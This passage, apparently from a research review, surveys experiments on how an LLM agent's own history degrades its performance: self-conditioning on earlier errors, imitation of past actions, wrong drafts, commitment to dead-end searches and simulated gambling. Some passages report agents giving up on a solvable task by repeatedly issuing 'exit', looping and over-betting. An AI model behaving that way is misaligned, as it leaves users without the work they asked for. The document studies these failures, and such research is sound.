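The formula assumes the same $p$ at every step. Self-conditioning breaks this assumption because a model becomes more likely to make errors once its history contains its own earlier errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 99% accurate until its first error and 90% accurate afterward. It would make 4.3 errors on average in 100 steps, compared with one at a constant 99%.

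At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, with or without self-conditioning, because self-conditioning can only start after the first error. It therefore matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a few errors, such as programming, where an agent can fix a mistake if it doesn't keep adding new ones. A long history, by contrast, could lower accuracy before the model has made any error.

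### Errors planted in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task easy enough that failures couldn't come from bad planning or missing knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and writes only the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one error doesn't make every later turn count as wrong.

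The researchers first let Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights run normally, without reasoning mode. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which is the rate expected from a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on.

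To find out why a model's accuracy falls over many turns, researchers replaced its earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length can't explain this further decline, because the histories were equally long.

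Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones on long tasks, but they were no better at handling errors in the record. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total. This fits the experiments of Jerry Wei and colleagues, in which larger models followed reversed labels more readily. It also resembles the mistake that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own outputs as evidence of how to do the task.

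The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models ran in reasoning mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations but don't separate their effects. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the text in the same style. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may also help, because the model then works out each turn afresh. When the researchers inspected the reasoning, they found no references to the earlier answers.

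A model can recompute the total without relying on anything it wrote before, because all the words are still in the prompt. An agent that has spent 60 steps editing a program has no similar list of inputs, unaffected by its earlier actions, to start again from.

Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still got worse as errors accumulated, even when the researchers wrote matching reasoning for the earlier turns. Asking the models to recheck their previous total helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window and accuracy later collapsed. Deleting all but the latest turns helped more, since each turn requires only the dictionary, the last total and the new word.

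Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in realistic tasks, using other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based home) resembled self-conditioning. Nobody altered the histories of these runs, so the percentages measure how often failed agents repeat themselves, and task difficulty could still be the cause.

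### False counts and irrelevant text

A wrong number in the history can also cause later errors if the model carries it forward. The running-sum experiment does not measure these inherited errors, but *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) is mainly about them.

Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record has a four-character code, two numbers and a random string. The model replies with a count of the records so far, the code, the sum of the two numbers and the string. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part of the answer separately to show which part failed first.

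In 20 ordinary runs, the count was right on all 8,000 lines, but the model got worse at recognising duplicates. In the first 200 steps it mistook one new code out of 3,860 for a duplicate, and in the second 200 it mistook 39 out of 3,740. Late in the runs it also missed a quarter of the duplicates of codes that had first appeared 150 steps earlier, but only 4% of those from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The growing history therefore made it harder for the model to find one item among many, but did not affect the count, whose last value was always on the model's previous line.

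Serval then put a block of irrelevant text in front of each new message and left it out of the history afterwards. The count now failed in all 20 runs, while errors in the code and the sum stayed below 1%. The total length of the prompt can't be the main reason, because at step 100 the block made the prompt only 14% longer, and in the ordinary runs the count stayed correct in far longer prompts. A list of the codes seen so far also broke the count in every run, even though it seemed to help with duplicates. A list of the same form with irrelevant codes broke it in 19 of 20 shorter runs. Any text between the last count and the next one may disrupt the pattern, but Serval did not establish the mechanism.

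In a further test, Serval changed one count in the model's past answers, at around step 100, to a value 10 too high. All 20 runs were still counting from the false value 20 steps later. This harm differs from self-conditioning, which produces new errors, because the model inherited one error and then added one correctly each time. The model was arguably following its instructions, because the task asked it to carry the count forward.

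When each later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant block, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 with neutral filler of the same length, and in none with the reminder. When the reminder appeared only once, after the first error, only four of the 15 affected runs then stayed correct to the end. However, the reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and an agent with such a program wouldn't need the model to count.

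Other experiments delete the model's replies instead of changing them. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested models on 48 maths problems that a user reveals piece by piece. In one version the prompt contained the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and in the other it contained only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with its replies and 17 without them. Llama-4 Scout solved 41 and 46, a difference that could be due to chance.

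Mistral-7B often failed by asking for more information at the last turn, when it already had everything it needed. It had correctly given the same reply at earlier turns. Even a correct reply can therefore lead to a later error, if the model repeats it after the situation has changed. But deleting the replies also shortens the prompt, so Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to their content.

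Şenol's second experiment used 100-turn tasks, such as tracking a budget or an inventory, whose questions did not get harder. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary shortens the prompt, removes old replies and supplies the correct state all at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The decline would have been hard to notice without the right answers, because the replies' logical coherence fell far less than their accuracy.

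### Imitation of earlier actions

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, use "conversational inertia" for a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier responses in a multi-turn task. They found that tokens in a new response attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in earlier responses. The tenth token, for example, attended to tokens around the tenth position. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a chart of attention, which gives "diagonal attention" its name. One would expect this pattern if the model were using its old responses as a template, and induction heads could produce such copying.

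If old responses encourage imitation, deleting them should help. Wan and colleagues compared four methods of handling the history in eight environments, including a maze, an online shop, ALFWorld and the number puzzle 2048. In the first three methods, the agent saw its full history, a sliding window of the last six rounds, or a summary of older rounds. In the fourth, periodic clearing, the history grew to 12 rounds before the program deleted all but the latest one. The table shows average scores out of 100 with reasoning mode off.

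| Model | Full history | Window | Summary | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

Every model did worst with the full history. Qwen did as well with periodic clearing as with summaries, even though clearing keeps no summary. This suggests that most of the gain from summarising came from removing old rounds. Clearing also did better than the window, although both leave about six rounds in the prompt on average, so the amount of history can't account for the whole difference. A window always contains several recent actions to imitate, while clearing regularly reduces them to one.

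Qwen also did worse with too little history, scoring 62.2 when it could see only the latest round. It scored 62.1 when the program kept six rounds at each clearing instead of one. The best setting let information build up for a while and then deleted nearly all of it. Wan and colleagues tuned the settings of each method, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

GPT-4o-mini did worse on ALFWorld when parts of its history were deleted. It scored 62.0 with the full history, 54.5 with clearing and 52.5 with the window. An agent looking for an object has to remember which cupboards it has already searched, and a short history makes it search them again. But Wan and colleagues describe an ALFWorld run in which Qwen concluded that the task was impossible and kept giving the command "exit" until the program cleared its history.

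These comparisons change both the information in the prompt and the actions the agent can imitate. A maze experiment comes closer to isolating imitation. Wan and colleagues started every run at the same position and planted four earlier moves in its history. The moves either led directly to that position (left, left, up, up) or went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Agents did much worse after the back-and-forth moves, when they scored 3.1 with a six-round window and 32.8 with periodic clearing.

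The harm lasted for the rest of the 60-step run, even though the planted moves had left the window after a few steps. This is probably because the agent had by then copied the loop, so its own moves kept the pattern in the window. The planted direct route also revealed more walls than the planted loop, because it passed more squares, but missing wall data alone is unlikely to make an agent keep looping for so long. Schmied and colleagues found a related bias in bandit tasks, where models favour actions that appear often in the history.

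Wan and colleagues then trained a model to resist the imitation. In each situation, they had the model choose one action from its full history and another from only the last six rounds. If the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the second. The loss for one such pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{\text{short}} \mid C)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{short}} \mid C)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{\text{long}} \mid C)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{long}} \mid C)}\right)$$

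where $C$ is the short history, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the action from the short history becomes more likely than it was and the action from the long history becomes less likely. The method needs no rewards, because it assumes that the short-history action is the better one.

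After this training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.6 points with clearing and lost 0.4 with the full history. It had less inertia to begin with, repeating its last action 6% of the time in a crafting game, compared with 28% for Qwen. The assumption behind the training would also be wrong in cases like GPT-4o-mini on ALFWorld, where the longer history led to better results.

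Diagonal attention fell by more than 10% in the trained Qwen model, a larger drop than in attention to earlier responses in general. This evidence is suggestive but correlational, because the training may have changed the model's behaviour in some other way and changed the attention pattern only as a side effect. Wan and colleagues say they have not shown that diagonal attention causes the poor performance. The maze experiment is better evidence of imitation because the researchers chose the planted moves, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

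### Wrong drafts in reasoning models

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that reasoning mode doesn't always solve the problem of past errors, despite what the running-sum result might suggest. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, together with one or two wrong solutions, and told each model to check those solutions before writing its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament.

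| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on mathematics, and GPT-OSS-20B lost considerably more. The two strongest models lost little or nothing, and on three other sets of competition problems a single wrong draft never lowered either model's score by more than six points. With so few problems, differences of that size are uncertain. The longer prompt is unlikely to explain the large losses, because adding correct drafts generally improved performance.

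Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. To find out what the models were taking from the draft, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the difference between two attempts is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' solutions had trees closer to the wrong draft's tree when they had seen the draft than when they had not, which suggests that they reused part of its structure even when they did not copy its answer.

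In runs where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much of their original accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas taking the most common answer from independent attempts improved its accuracy.

These results are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues because the records were different. The running-sum history contained only totals, which a reasoning model could ignore and add up the numbers again. The drafts contained a whole line of argument, and the instructions required the model to read it. Reasoning seems to protect a model best when the model can do the next step without consulting its earlier work. Still, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach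 the right answer even after researchers insert an error into their own reasoning.

Only the harm from past errors has direct evidence of persisting in reasoning models, where it ranges from severe in some small models to slight in the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Among models without reasoning, the length of the history alone lowered accuracy in the smaller ones but hardly affected the largest over 100 short turns. A working agent's history contains files and search results far longer than those turns, so length could have a larger effect there.

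The best causal evidence for repetition comes from the looping moves planted in the maze, but Wan and colleagues ran all eight environments without reasoning mode. They found that clearing helped a specialised web-research model, which scored 29.3 with clearing and at most 25.0 with a sliding window, but they didn't plant any actions for it to imitate. These experiments therefore don't test whether a reasoning model would continue a planted loop.

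## Experiments on commitment to earlier choices

An agent can repeat an action without being committed to an earlier choice. Suppose it has to find out which organisation a certain curator founded, and it searches for the same member of the organising committee a fifth time. It may be copying the form of its last four actions, as in conversational inertia. It may have settled on her as the curator and be interpreting all new evidence in her favour. It may be continuing because it has already made four searches for her, which in people is called the sunk-cost effect. Or she may still be the best lead, in which case a fifth search is the right choice.

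All four explanations fit the same transcript, but they predict different experimental results. Deleting or reformatting the old actions should weaken copying, and hiding a chosen answer should weaken the preference for it. A sunk-cost effect should grow with the work already put into a lead, even when the lead is no more promising. A justified choice should change if and only if the evidence does.

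### A repetition term in an equation for choice

One way to separate habit from preference is to record many choices and fit an equation with one term for habit and another for preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The models played three economic games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one game, each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns less than one token to the player who contributed it but more than one to the two players combined.

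The probability that a model chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, q(s,a) + b\,R_a\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, q(s,a') + b\,R_{a'}\}}$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the value of the action, given how much weight the model gives to its own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow those values. $R_a$ is 1 for the action the model took in the previous round and 0 for every other action, so $b$ measures the model's tendency to repeat its previous action, and a negative $b$ means it tends to switch.

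If two actions have equal value and $b$ is 1, the model repeats its last action with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. If the other action is better by $1/\beta$, the difference in value cancels the bias toward repeating, and the probability is 50%. The model is more likely to repeat than to switch as long as the old action is worse by less than $b/\beta$. If $b$ is zero, a model may still choose the same action every round, but only because that action is the best each time.

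The full version also allows for random choices, short-sighted planning and a lower weight on future rewards. Abels and colleagues estimate all of these together with the preferences, so that a habit isn't mistaken for a value. But a value could still be mistaken for a habit. For example, a model might contribute 5 of its 10 tokens every round because it regards half as the decent amount. The equation has no term for that motive, so the fit could attribute the repetition to $b$, even though the model would have contributed 5 with no record of the previous round. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making. The full version predicts new choices better than several simpler ones, but none of their main comparisons removes the repetition term alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from that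 term.

### Search results presented as the model's own

An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the options the same and changing who appears to have made the earlier choice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, gave six models identical web search results in two forms. In the "own search" form, the prompt contained an assistant message with the search command, followed by the results. In the "outside material" form, the results appeared in the user's message as reference text, with no sign that the model had searched for them. Both forms included the same reminder that the model could reject the results and search again.

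Three people had judged every set of results from the page summaries, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. In 245 cases the results were useless and the right move was a new search. In 209 cases at least one page was worth opening. The table shows the percentage of right moves.

| Model | Useless results, own search | Useless results, outside material | Useful results, own search | Useful results, outside material |
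|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.8 | 81.6 | 95.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 62.4 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 25.3 | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1 | 41.2 | 97.6 | 96.7 |

Every model was 14 to 39 percentage points worse at rejecting useless results when the search appeared to be its own. Zhang and colleagues call this "inertia bias" and attribute it to a loss of objectivity about one's own actions.

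The last two columns complicate that reading. With useful results, the models did better when the search was their own. They were readier to open a page in general, which helps when there is a good page and hurts when there isn't. Psychologists separate readiness from discernment with a measure called $d'$, which here would be

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share opened when useful}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share opened when useless})$$

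where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. GPT-4.1 opened a page in 97.6% of useful cases and 79.6% of useless ones when the search was its own, and in 85.7% and 40.8% when it was outside material. That gives a $d'$ of 1.2 and 1.3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $d'$ is 2.4 in both forms, and the largest change is Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 1.6 to 2.1. (GPT-4o has no finite value for its own searches, because it opened a page in every useful case.) So the models became much readier to open a page, but most of them became only slightly worse at telling good results from bad.

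That readiness could be commitment to a query, or it could be a habit learned in training, since opening a page is presumably the usual next step after a search in the transcripts on which agents train. Qwen3-max wrote all the queries, and the researchers placed them in the assistant message for the other models. "Ownership" in this experiment therefore means only that the chat format attributed a query to the model.

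Format alone can have effects of this size. Zhang and colleagues also tested a compact layout, which shows the task, the query and the results without the agent's history. Compared with presenting the search as outside material, this layout raised the share of useless results that GPT-4o rejected from 25.3% to 71.8%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.4% to 46.1%. Neither layout presents the search as the model's own, yet for GPT-4o the difference between them is more than twice the ownership gap.

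The researchers used the compact layout as a filter in a working search agent. Without the filter, the agent's score on GAIA with GPT-4o fell from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of four questions out of 165. An agent that opens a useless page can usually search again, so a large bias in one decision need not lower its final score much.

### Dead ends and sunk costs

A search agent is more likely to go wrong by following a bad lead for many steps. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, planted such leads in 200 small invented worlds. In one of them, the agent has to name the organisation founded by the curator of the "Norwick Trials". Four documents lead to the answer through the curator's delegation. The bad lead is another chain of documents, which goes from the organising committee to a woman called Ilsa Kalvane and ends at an unrelated company.

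Before the agent took its first real step, Xiao and Yu added up to ten searches along the dead end to its history, each with the results the search tool would have returned. For comparison, they wrote a neutral history of the same shape and nearly the same length, with searches for unrelated people and organisations. The agent then had 12 tool calls. They counted a switch if at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

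Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after neutral work and 23.5% after the dead end. Of the 76.5-point drop, 13 points come from having any long history and 63.5 from the dead end specifically. The table gives the second figure for each model, along with the result of a separate test of whether it mattered who did the work.

| Model | Drop in switching, dead end against neutral history | Change in switching when the work is another assistant's |
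|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

All the drops except MiniMax's are statistically significant. But apart from Qwen3-Next, every model still found its way to the productive route in more than 80% of runs. (Claude Fable 5 could not take the dead-end test, because its safety filter rejects invented tool histories.)

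Xiao and Yu classify this experiment under sunk cost, but it doesn't isolate the effect of effort already spent. Both histories contain ten steps of work, but only the dead-end history gives the agent a lead to pursue, a named person with an apparent link to the question. The history also ends with an instruction to continue the investigation from where it left off. An agent that follows this instruction and pursues the only lead it has will look as if it is persisting because of its earlier effort. The agent also doesn't know that the lead is a dead end, so a few more searches along it may be reasonable.

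A sunk-cost effect should also grow with the investment. Qwen3-Next's switching had already dropped sharply after two dead-end steps, which suggests that the lead itself caused most of the drop. The other models showed smaller drops or none between two and ten steps. A cleaner test would give two agents the same lead and the same facts about it, but one agent would have spent two searches on it and the other ten.

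Xiao and Yu also tested agents that ran the searches themselves instead of starting from a planted history. The search tool returned results favouring the dead end for the first five searches, then worked normally. Among runs that reached a normal search, between 49% (Haiku 4.5) and 99% (MiniMax M2.5) then switched. Qwen3-Next, which had switched least often with a planted history, switched in 24 of 25. But only one in eight of its runs lasted that long, and those may well have been the runs most likely to switch anyway.

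### Whether the two search studies conflict

The last column of the table appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues. It shows what Xiao and Yu call "provenance", the effect of attributing the earlier work to the model or to another assistant. They wrote out the dead-end steps as plain text before the question. One version described the steps as "the work you have done so far", and the other as notes left by a previous assistant that had worked on the question. If models continue with earlier work because it is their own, they should switch more often when it is attributed to another assistant. No model showed a detectable difference, and the largest estimate, for Qwen3-Next, was in the opposite direction.

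Xiao and Yu changed the words of the chat but kept its format fixed, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the format by including an assistant message with a search command in only one version. Both results would follow if models respond to the position of text in the chat and are little affected by a sentence that states who wrote it.

The two studies also measured different behaviour in different models. Zhang and colleagues looked at a single decision, immediately after a useless search. Xiao and Yu asked whether an agent switched at any time in its remaining 12 calls, which gave it many chances to recover from a bad first step. Judging by the confidence intervals, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol switched in nearly every run under either wording, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of ownership in those models.

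The studies are therefore compatible, but neither supports a strong claim about ownership itself. An experiment to settle the question would need to test all four combinations of the two changes, including one where the query appears in an assistant message but the model is told it came from another agent. Wording can also matter. In the bandit tasks of Schubert and colleagues, a bias in learning from rewards disappeared when the prompt no longer described the choices as the model's own.

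### A first answer left in view

Preferring one's earlier answer is different from repeating a search. Researchers can test this preference in language models in a way that is impossible with people, because a model, unlike a person, has no memory of its earlier answer unless the answer is in the prompt.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing a model its earlier answer affects how often it changes that answer. A model answered a question with two options, received advice from a second model along with a statement of that adviser's accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The prompt showed the model's first answer in some trials and hid it in others. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview all changed their answers less often when the prompt showed the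 first answer, and their confidence in it was higher.

Bayes' rule shows how often the models should have changed their answers. If a model is 70% sure of its answer, the odds that it is right are 7 to 3. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to recommend the right option as the wrong one. Supporting advice multiplies the odds by 4, to 28 to 3, or 90%. Opposing advice divides them by 4, to 7 to 12, or 37%, so the model should switch. In general, a model should switch when the adviser disagrees and the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence.

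Showing the model its first answer in the prompt should make almost no difference to this calculation, because the model derived that answer from the question and its weights, and it still has both. Ortega and colleagues would also have the model discount the answer as evidence about the world, because the answer is its own action. A model that becomes more confident after seeing its answer seems to count the same evidence twice.

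Showing a model its earlier answer can have this effect without anything like pride, because a sentence that names one of the two options makes that option a more likely continuation, whoever wrote it. Comparing shown with hidden answers does not by itself separate this explanation from a preference for the model's own view. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, whereas Bayes' rule moves the odds by the same factor in both directions. The same model might therefore hold to an answer too firmly, then give it up too easily after an objection.

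Xiao and Yu's experiments give some further evidence that stating an opinion doesn't always commit a model to it. In another set of invented worlds, they told models to write down a hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points compared with no hypothesis, and the only detectable change was an improvement in GLM-5. Three models did much worse when the user instead suggested a wrong answer and asked them to check it: accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.0 for Qwen3-Next. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the user's suggestion names a candidate who appears in the documents, while a model's own guess about an invented world will often name nobody who does.

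### Removing past results from experiment selection

Staying close to earlier choices is often sensible when choosing experiments. A chemist who has found a good combination of ligand and solvent will usually try similar ones. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stay too close to their earlier choices. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose experiments from seven real datasets. In one, they had to find the best of 1,728 recipes for a reaction by choosing five at a time for ten rounds.

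To describe the choices, the researchers fitted an equation much like the one Abels and colleagues used for games:

$$P(x) \propto \exp\{V \mu(x) + U \sigma(x)\}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is a statistical model's prediction for candidate $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ is how uncertain that prediction is. A high $V$ means the agent chooses candidates with good predictions, and a high $U$ means it chooses candidates with uncertain predictions. The language models had lower values of $U$ than standard statistical methods. In reasoning mode, they stayed closer to the candidates already in the prompt than any method except one that changes a single ingredient of the best recipe at random. Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness".

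The models kept ordering experiments close to their earlier ones, but the researchers found evidence that they had not made up their minds. Another model, GPT-5 mini, read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be part of the best recipe. These beliefs lacked the martingale property of a Bayesian predictor. They tended to shift too far towards each new batch of results, with the largest shift after the first batch.

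About 92% of the models' reasoning texts also mentioned exploration, and adding an instruction to consider uncertainty had no measurable effect. But for models without tools, a stated intention to explore had almost no relation to how new the chosen candidates were. The models had to find untried candidates themselves, as in Karim and Keon's protein task and unlike in a bandit task.

Akke and colleagues then gave the models a statistical tool that ranks candidates by predicted value, either alone or combined with uncertainty. This moved $U$ about halfway towards the methods that seek out uncertainty. Finally, they deleted the table of past results from the prompt, so the models could learn from those results only through the tool's recommendations. $U$ rose to about the level of Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by acting on random draws from its posterior distribution. The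 models' intentions to explore also matched their choices more closely.

Removing the history did not clearly improve the search results. Scores rose on some data sets and fell on others, and the overall difference was too uncertain to show whether removal helped or hurt. It seemed to help more where wide exploration is useful, with a correlation of 0.6, but with only seven data sets the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.96. Staying near the history may have been the better strategy where good recipes lie close together.

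It is also unclear how much of the change came from the models. An agent that can't see past results has little to go on except the tool's list, so it will tend to inherit the tool's taste for uncertainty. Akke and colleagues see the closer match between intentions and choices as a sign that the behaviour itself changed. But an agent that intends to explore can simply choose a ranking that gives weight to uncertainty, which would produce the same match. The runs without history also switched off the tool's option to include or exclude particular ingredients, because agents that couldn't see their earlier filters kept applying the same ones. (The researchers also varied the two changes separately, with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.)

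The experiment shows that past results in the prompt affect where an agent looks next. It doesn't test whether this happens because the agent chose those experiments. To test that, the researchers would have to give the agent the same table and say the data came from another laboratory.

### Losses on a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) applies the strongest human label in this literature, addiction, to the behavior of language models. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku played a simulated slot machine. A model started with $100 and could bet or stop in each round. A bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so the average return on a dollar was 90 cents and the best decision was not to play.

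The models rarely lost everything when their bets were fixed at 10 dollars. When they could choose their own bets, the bankruptcy rate ranged from about 6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the models set their own targets also increased the bankruptcy rate. Lee and colleagues found ideas in the models' explanations that are familiar from research on problem gamblers, such as the belief that a win is due after several losses and the wish to win back lost money.

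Bet size explains much of the difference in bankruptcies. A player who always bets 10 dollars can't go broke before round ten, and the chance of ten straight losses is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A player who bets 50 dollars has a $0.7^2$, or 49%, chance of going broke in two rounds, and one who bets everything has a 70% chance of going broke in the first. None of these players responds to earlier results. A model that tends to bet large amounts will therefore go bankrupt often, even if it never chases losses.

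To test whether a model chases losses, an experimenter has to vary the history of the game and keep everything else equal. They could stop two games at a balance of 60 dollars, write one history in which the model has just lost 40 dollars and another in which its balance has fallen and then recovered, and compare the next bets. If the bets were equal, the earlier losses would have mattered only through the balance. If they differed, the model might still be continuing a familiar kind of story, since its training text contains many accounts of gamblers who raise their stakes after a loss.

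Lee and colleagues also made a Llama model's choices riskier or safer by changing some of its internal features. This is evidence that the bets depend on something more general than the wording of one prompt. It does not show that the model has a craving, because a cautious investor's brain presumably also represents risk. Addiction in people builds up over months and persists between gambling sessions, whereas these models began every game with the same weights and an empty history, so losses in one game could not affect the next.

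## Experiments that train models to learn from their history

The models in the slot-machine games, like most in the earlier experiments, had habits from a training process that the experimenters did not control. Other researchers change the training to find out where in-context learning comes from and whether a model can get better at it. They keep the weights fixed during the test.

A higher score after training doesn't by itself show that a model learns better from its history. For example, if the red button is always the best one in training, a model can learn to press red and score well without using its history. If the best button changes at random from run to run, the model can find it only from the rewards in its prompt.

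### Regression and the variety of training tasks

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on regression problems. Each training prompt listed inputs and outputs of a newly drawn function, typically a linear function of 20 numbers, so memorising any one function would not help. The trained networks predicted the outputs of new linear functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. One possible explanation is that the attention layers perform gradient descent.

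Language models aren't trained on lists of random functions, so the result doesn't explain why they learn in context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the statistics of the training data. They trained networks on sequences of labelled handwritten characters, where the label of the last character could be predicted either from the network's weights or from an earlier copy in the same sequence. The networks relied more on the sequence when copies of a character came close together, when there were many rare characters and when the same character varied in appearance.

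Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname may occur ten times on one page and nowhere else in the training data, so storing it in the weights hardly helps, but looking back up the page helps a lot. Common words occur throughout the training data, so storing them in the weights is useful. Chan and colleagues' networks kept both abilities, using the weights and using the context, when a few characters were very common and most were rare. The frequencies roughly matched those of words in a language, where the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. With 1,000 items, that rule gives the most common one 13% of all occurrences and the rarest about 0.013%.

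In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues returned to regression but drew a fixed list of tasks before training and reused it. When the list was short, the networks learned to recall the tasks on it. For example, a network that has learned to recall lines with slopes 1 and 3 will predict with slope 1 when the prompt contains points from a line with slope 1.5, because 1 is the nearest slope on its list. More points from that line only make it more confident in slope 1. Once the list held on the order of ten thousand tasks, the networks behaved like ridge regression, which can fit any slope.

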